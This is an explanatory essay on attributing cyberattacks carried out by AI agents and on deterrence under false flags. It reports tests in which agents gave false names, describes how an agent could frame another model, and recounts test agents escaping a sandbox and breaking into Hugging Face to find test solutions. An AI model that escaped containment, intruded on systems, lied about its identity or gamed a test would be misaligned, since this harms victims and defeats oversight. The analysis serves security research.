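The writing became more valuable when agents lied. In a separate test with six models and one decoy, the researchers told the agents to give a false name:

| Method | No instruction to lie | Told to give a false name |
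|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 95% correct | 8% correct |
| Writing alone | 81% correct | 77% correct |

The combined method also fell to 8 per cent, because it accepted any plausible name. Pasquini and colleagues propose accepting a name only if it belongs to a model whose writing they have on file, which raised the figure to 79 per cent. But every false name in the test belonged to a model outside their files. An agent that named another model in the files would get past this safeguard, creating a false flag that implicates the wrong model. The researchers also did not ask any agent to imitate another model's style.

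A different decoy identified the harness, the program that connects a model to its tools, from behaviour that the harness usually controls, such as how long it waits for a slow reply. In tests with four harnesses, the decoy identified the right one in 92 per cent of runs. An attacker who knows about the method could change some of this behaviour.

Correctly identifying the AI software used in an attack doesn't identify the person using it. DeepSeek is a Chinese model, but anyone can download it, so finding it behind an attack is very weak evidence that China was responsible. Identifying the software is more useful as a lead. If only the model's maker runs it, investigators know which company to ask for records. An unusual combination of model and harness may also connect two attacks.

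*Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for linking attacks from the same campaign. In its hypothetical scenario, one adversary sends malicious instructions at different times to several AI agents in an organisation. The method compares the wording of the instructions and the order in which the agents used their tools. Given one pair of sessions from the same campaign and one unrelated pair, it scored the related pair higher about 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The data were artificial, and the researchers did not test an attacker who could see the scores and adapt. The method groups attacks without identifying who is behind them, and a forger who copied another campaign's wording might get an attack added to the wrong group.

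AI can also help with the analysis. In 2025 researchers used it to attribute WhisperGate, malware that damaged Ukrainian government computers in January 2022. Western governments had already blamed Russian military intelligence, so a model could have learned the answer from published reports. A correct result here is therefore poor evidence of how well AI would attribute an unsolved attack, especially one with planted clues. Overconfidence is especially dangerous when a clue may be forged, and Balassone and colleagues cite work by Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, who found that language models give inconsistent and overconfident attributions.

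## Deterrence and accountability when the attacker is uncertain

A government deters an attack by convincing the attacker that it would lose more than it gained. According to the Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial*, this takes a credible threat of defeat or punishment. Good defences can defeat an unidentified intruder, but a government has to know who attacked before it can punish them. William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defence, said in 2010 that a missile comes with "a return address" but a computer virus generally does not.

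Many writers have concluded that doubt about the culprit undermines deterrence. A threat to punish works only if the attacker believes it, and the attacker has less to fear from a victim who is unsure whom to punish and may do nothing or punish someone else. Suppose an attack would bring its sponsor a benefit of 30 and retaliation would bring it a loss of 100. If the victim would correctly identify and punish the sponsor half the time, the expected loss is 50 and the sponsor holds back. If a false flag cuts that chance to one in five, the expected loss is 20 and the attack is worth making.

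The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that attackers are more likely to be identified when the attack is serious. Victims investigate harder when they suffer more damage. A large attack also takes more planning and reconnaissance, which gives the attacker more chances to make a mistake. On this view, attribution tends to succeed for the most serious attacks and fails mostly for minor intrusions, so attackers who know this keep their attacks small.

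NotPetya and the attack on the Olympics fit Lindsay's argument, since governments eventually blamed the GRU for both. Stuxnet fits it less well, because the damage was serious but nobody in Iran was looking for a foreign cyberattack. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, recount that Iran's centrifuges malfunctioned for more than a year while the Iranians suspected faulty parts, engineering mistakes or domestic sabotage.

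If AI agents mean that fewer people could expose a large attack, they weaken part of Lindsay's argument, but the victim still has just as much reason to investigate.

### How one aggressive attacker shelters the others

Baliga and colleagues built a mathematical model of deterrence with several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker at a time gets an opportunity to strike, and it decides whether to do so. The defender sees only a noisy signal, which represents all its evidence about where an attack came from, such as the servers, the targets and the style of the code. The defender may miss an attack, see one that never happened or suspect the wrong attacker. It estimates how likely each suspect is to be guilty from the signal and how often that suspect attacks, then decides whether to retaliate.

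The model sets the loss from punishing an innocent party at 1 and the benefit of retaliating at *y*. A defender that believes with probability *b* that a suspect is guilty expects to gain *y* − (1 − *b*) by retaliating, so it retaliates when *b* is greater than 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.25, the defender must be more than 75 per cent sure that the suspect is guilty. Each attacker strikes if the benefit of doing so outweighs the added risk of being punished.

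The main result is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too. If Russia attacks more often, any ambiguous attack is more likely to be Russian, so the defender becomes less suspicious of everyone else. The others then run less risk and attack more often. As Baliga puts it in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, "anybody can hack us and we would think it's likely Russia". The effect is limited because the defender's suspicion of each attacker depends on how active that attacker is relative to the others. If every attacker became twice as active, each would be at least as suspect as before.

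Baliga and colleagues also model an attacker that can imitate the others. Other things being equal, it prefers to imitate a suspect that attacks often and whose attacks are easy to detect, identify and copy. A distinctive style therefore makes a group easier to frame, because clues pointing to it are more convincing. North Korea fitted this description in 2018, after the Sony attack and years of published research on Lazarus malware.

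### When better attribution backfires

In the model, deterrence improves when the defender has fewer false alarms, or when it detects attacks it used to miss and can tell who launched them. But detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the defender cannot tell who is responsible.

In one example, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. It misses a third of each country's attacks. Of the attacks it detects, all the Israeli ones look Israeli, while half of the Saudi ones look Israeli and half look Saudi. Israel takes 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50 per cent. An attack that looks Israeli therefore has a 76 per cent chance of being Israeli, and one that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, so Iran retaliates in both cases.

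Suppose Iran begins to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look Saudi. At the old rates of attack, only 38 per cent of attacks that look Saudi would really be Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating for them. Saudi Arabia no longer risks punishment and attacks at every opportunity. Some of its attacks look Israeli, which lowers the probability that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli to 62 per cent. Iran then stops retaliating for Israeli-looking attacks too, and both countries attack whenever they can.

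By the same logic, a defender may be better off missing an attack than detecting it without being able to identify the attacker. The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* makes this point for policymakers. Baliga and colleagues illustrate it with Solar Sunrise, a 1998 investigation into break-ins at US military computers. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Such an error gives officials reason to doubt the evidence when Iraq is responsible.

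Seeking too much certainty about who attacked can also weaken deterrence. Suppose the United States learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but that appears in only some North Korean attacks. An apparent North Korean attack without the code now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States becomes less willing to retaliate. In the researchers' example, this raises the probability that North Korea attacks from 25 to 33 per cent.

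These results follow from assumptions, not from measurements of how governments behave. One assumption is that the defender always knows how reliable its evidence is. A government that has not noticed how common forgery has become would make different mistakes.

### What happens to a fixed threshold

Suppose a government retaliates against Group A only when it is more than 80 per cent sure that A is guilty. As in the earlier invented example, A carries out 300 of every 1,000 attacks and leaves a certain marker in 180 of them. The government has no other evidence.

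| How often other attackers show the marker | Marked attacks by A | Marked attacks by others | Government that assumes a rate of 0.1% | Government that knows the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 180 | 1 | Retaliates | Retaliates |
| 5% | 180 | 35 | Retaliates | Retaliates |
| 30% | 180 | 210 | Retaliates | Does not retaliate |

In the bottom row, a government that still thinks forgery is rare retaliates against A 390 times, and A is innocent in 210 of those cases. A government that knows the true rate is only 46 per cent confident that A is responsible, so it does not retaliate, and A also escapes punishment for the 180 cases in which it was guilty. A well-informed government stops retaliating once the marker appears in more than about 6.4 per cent of other attackers' attacks. If it appears in 30 per cent of them, A would have to be behind two-thirds of all attacks before the marker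 again made the government 80 per cent sure.

Real governments can look for other evidence, especially intelligence that a forger could not have touched. They can also choose a milder response, such as sanctions, which does less harm if they are wrong and so needs less certainty. But Baliga and colleagues find that having a milder option can weaken deterrence, because a government may use it where it would otherwise hit back harder. They also find that a government should commit in advance to retaliate more readily after some kinds of attack, though perhaps less readily after those that are hardest to attribute. Extra threats are most useful against adversaries whose decisions they could change, and those are not necessarily the adversaries that attack most.

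### More suspects and less time

AI may weaken deterrence even if nobody plants any evidence. If only two groups could have carried out an attack, both were equally likely to have done it, and a clue favours one of them by nine to one, the probability that this group is guilty is 90 per cent. If AI gives the same ability to eight more groups that are just as likely to have done it, and the clue favours the suspect by nine to one over each of them, the probability falls to 50 per cent. The loss of certainty is greatest in cases like Stuxnet, where investigators could rule out nearly everyone because the attack required so much skill.

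It is uncertain how far this has already happened. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 gained administrator-level access to several of its computing clusters within 13 hours of first running code there. The agents ran mainly on an unreleased research model that few people could use, but many more people may eventually have models that can do this.

Attributing a cyberattack can take a long time. Floyd (2018), in *Attribution and Operational Art*, treats attribution as a contest over time that starts for the victim when the attack is detected, and in which the attacker benefits from any delay in being identified. Sakellariadis, in *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'*, argues that states are less inclined to rely on punishment when attribution takes longer and requires more knowledge. Punishment is still possible after a slow investigation, since prosecutors can bring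 charges years later. Delay is most dangerous when an attack is still under way and a government feels it must respond before it knows who is responsible.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asked readers to imagine that the model behind the attack had come from a Chinese company. "This would be an international crisis," he wrote, without explaining how it would unfold. In his scenario, investigators would have identified the right company, and the danger would be wrongly assuming that the Chinese government had ordered the attack. Baliga and colleagues suggest that fear of false flags is one reason the United States has been reluctant to retaliate for intrusions traced to China, so the uncertainty that weakens deterrence may also prevent some escalation.

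### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI system ran the whole attack. The company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually take days. It could trace what the intruder had done and which credentials it had touched, but did not know which model was behind the attack or who was running it.

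OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could find and exploit software flaws. The agents escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a software service that OpenAI had connected to it, then broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to the test.

OpenAI did not realise at first that its agents were responsible for the breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report states that the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems led staff to the test. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and its investigators had also found the same storage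 account and the name of an OpenAI server. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned of its agents' responsibility from this exchange. OpenAI disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

The match is strong evidence because two companies found the same credentials and account in separate investigations. But it depended on OpenAI noticing what its agents had done and reporting it. Hugging Face had clues that might eventually have led to OpenAI, but a hostile owner would not have supplied the matching evidence. Neither company describes any evidence planted to blame someone else, although Hugging Face mentions separating real damage from "decoy activity". Apparently there was no false flag, yet the source of the attack remained unknown for a week after the intrusion ended.

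### Who is responsible

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its own agencies do. For private hackers, the usual test is whether they acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, as set out in articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The International Court of Justice has interpreted control strictly. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but that this did not make it responsible for their abuses. The United States would have needed effective control of the operations in which the abuses were committed.

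A UN group of government experts agreed in 2015 that states should substantiate any accusation that another state has committed a wrongful cyber act. They added that an attack's apparent origin in a state's territory may not be enough to blame that state. This norm is voluntary and does not specify how much evidence an accuser needs or who should see it. Britain and the United States say international law does not require them to publish their evidence.

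On the published facts, the Hugging Face intrusion does not meet the test for state responsibility. The agents belonged to a private company, and no government is known to have instructed, directed or controlled them. The United States is not responsible simply because the company is American. The same would be true of China in Schneier's scenario, unless an accuser could show that the Chinese government was behind the attack. An AI agent that escaped from a military agency would be a harder case. States are generally responsible for their agencies even when those agencies exceed their orders, but it is unclear how that rule applies to software that nobody told to attack.

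US criminal law does not give a clear answer either. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the agents' actions would probably have broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if a human had carried them out, but no individual directed them. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, points out that the models were told to hack, but not to break into another company. According to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, the act requires intent, and by August 2026 no court had considered how to establish intent when an AI program causes an intrusion.

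Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI and compared the case to the Morris worm, an experiment that spread out of control in 1988. The comparison is imperfect because Robert Morris deliberately released his worm onto the internet, while OpenAI says it meant to keep its agents isolated.

Civil claims may not require proof that anyone intended the intrusion. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior compares such cases to one in which a self-driving car runs a red light, where a court can infer fault from the circumstances without examining the car's data. Lior thinks AI developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, though companies that host or deploy a model may share it. The prospect of paying damages can make developers more careful to prevent attacks that nobody decided to make, which a threat of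 retaliation cannot deter.

California took this approach on 16 November 2026, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports Bonta's claim that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew that the models it was testing were dangerous and that the test environment was flawed. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed the state's investigation.

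OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) partly supports this, noting that Anthropic's models also broke into three organisations' systems during tests. But that does not show that OpenAI took enough care. Its report says that staff traced an alert on 27 June to an earlier run of the same kind of test and decided they did not need to stop it. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

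California and OpenAI agree on whose agents broke into Hugging Face but disagree about whether OpenAI should have prevented it. California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size unless the court counts a great many violations. The Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta, the state's attorney general, also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Those orders would probably affect OpenAI more than the penalties.
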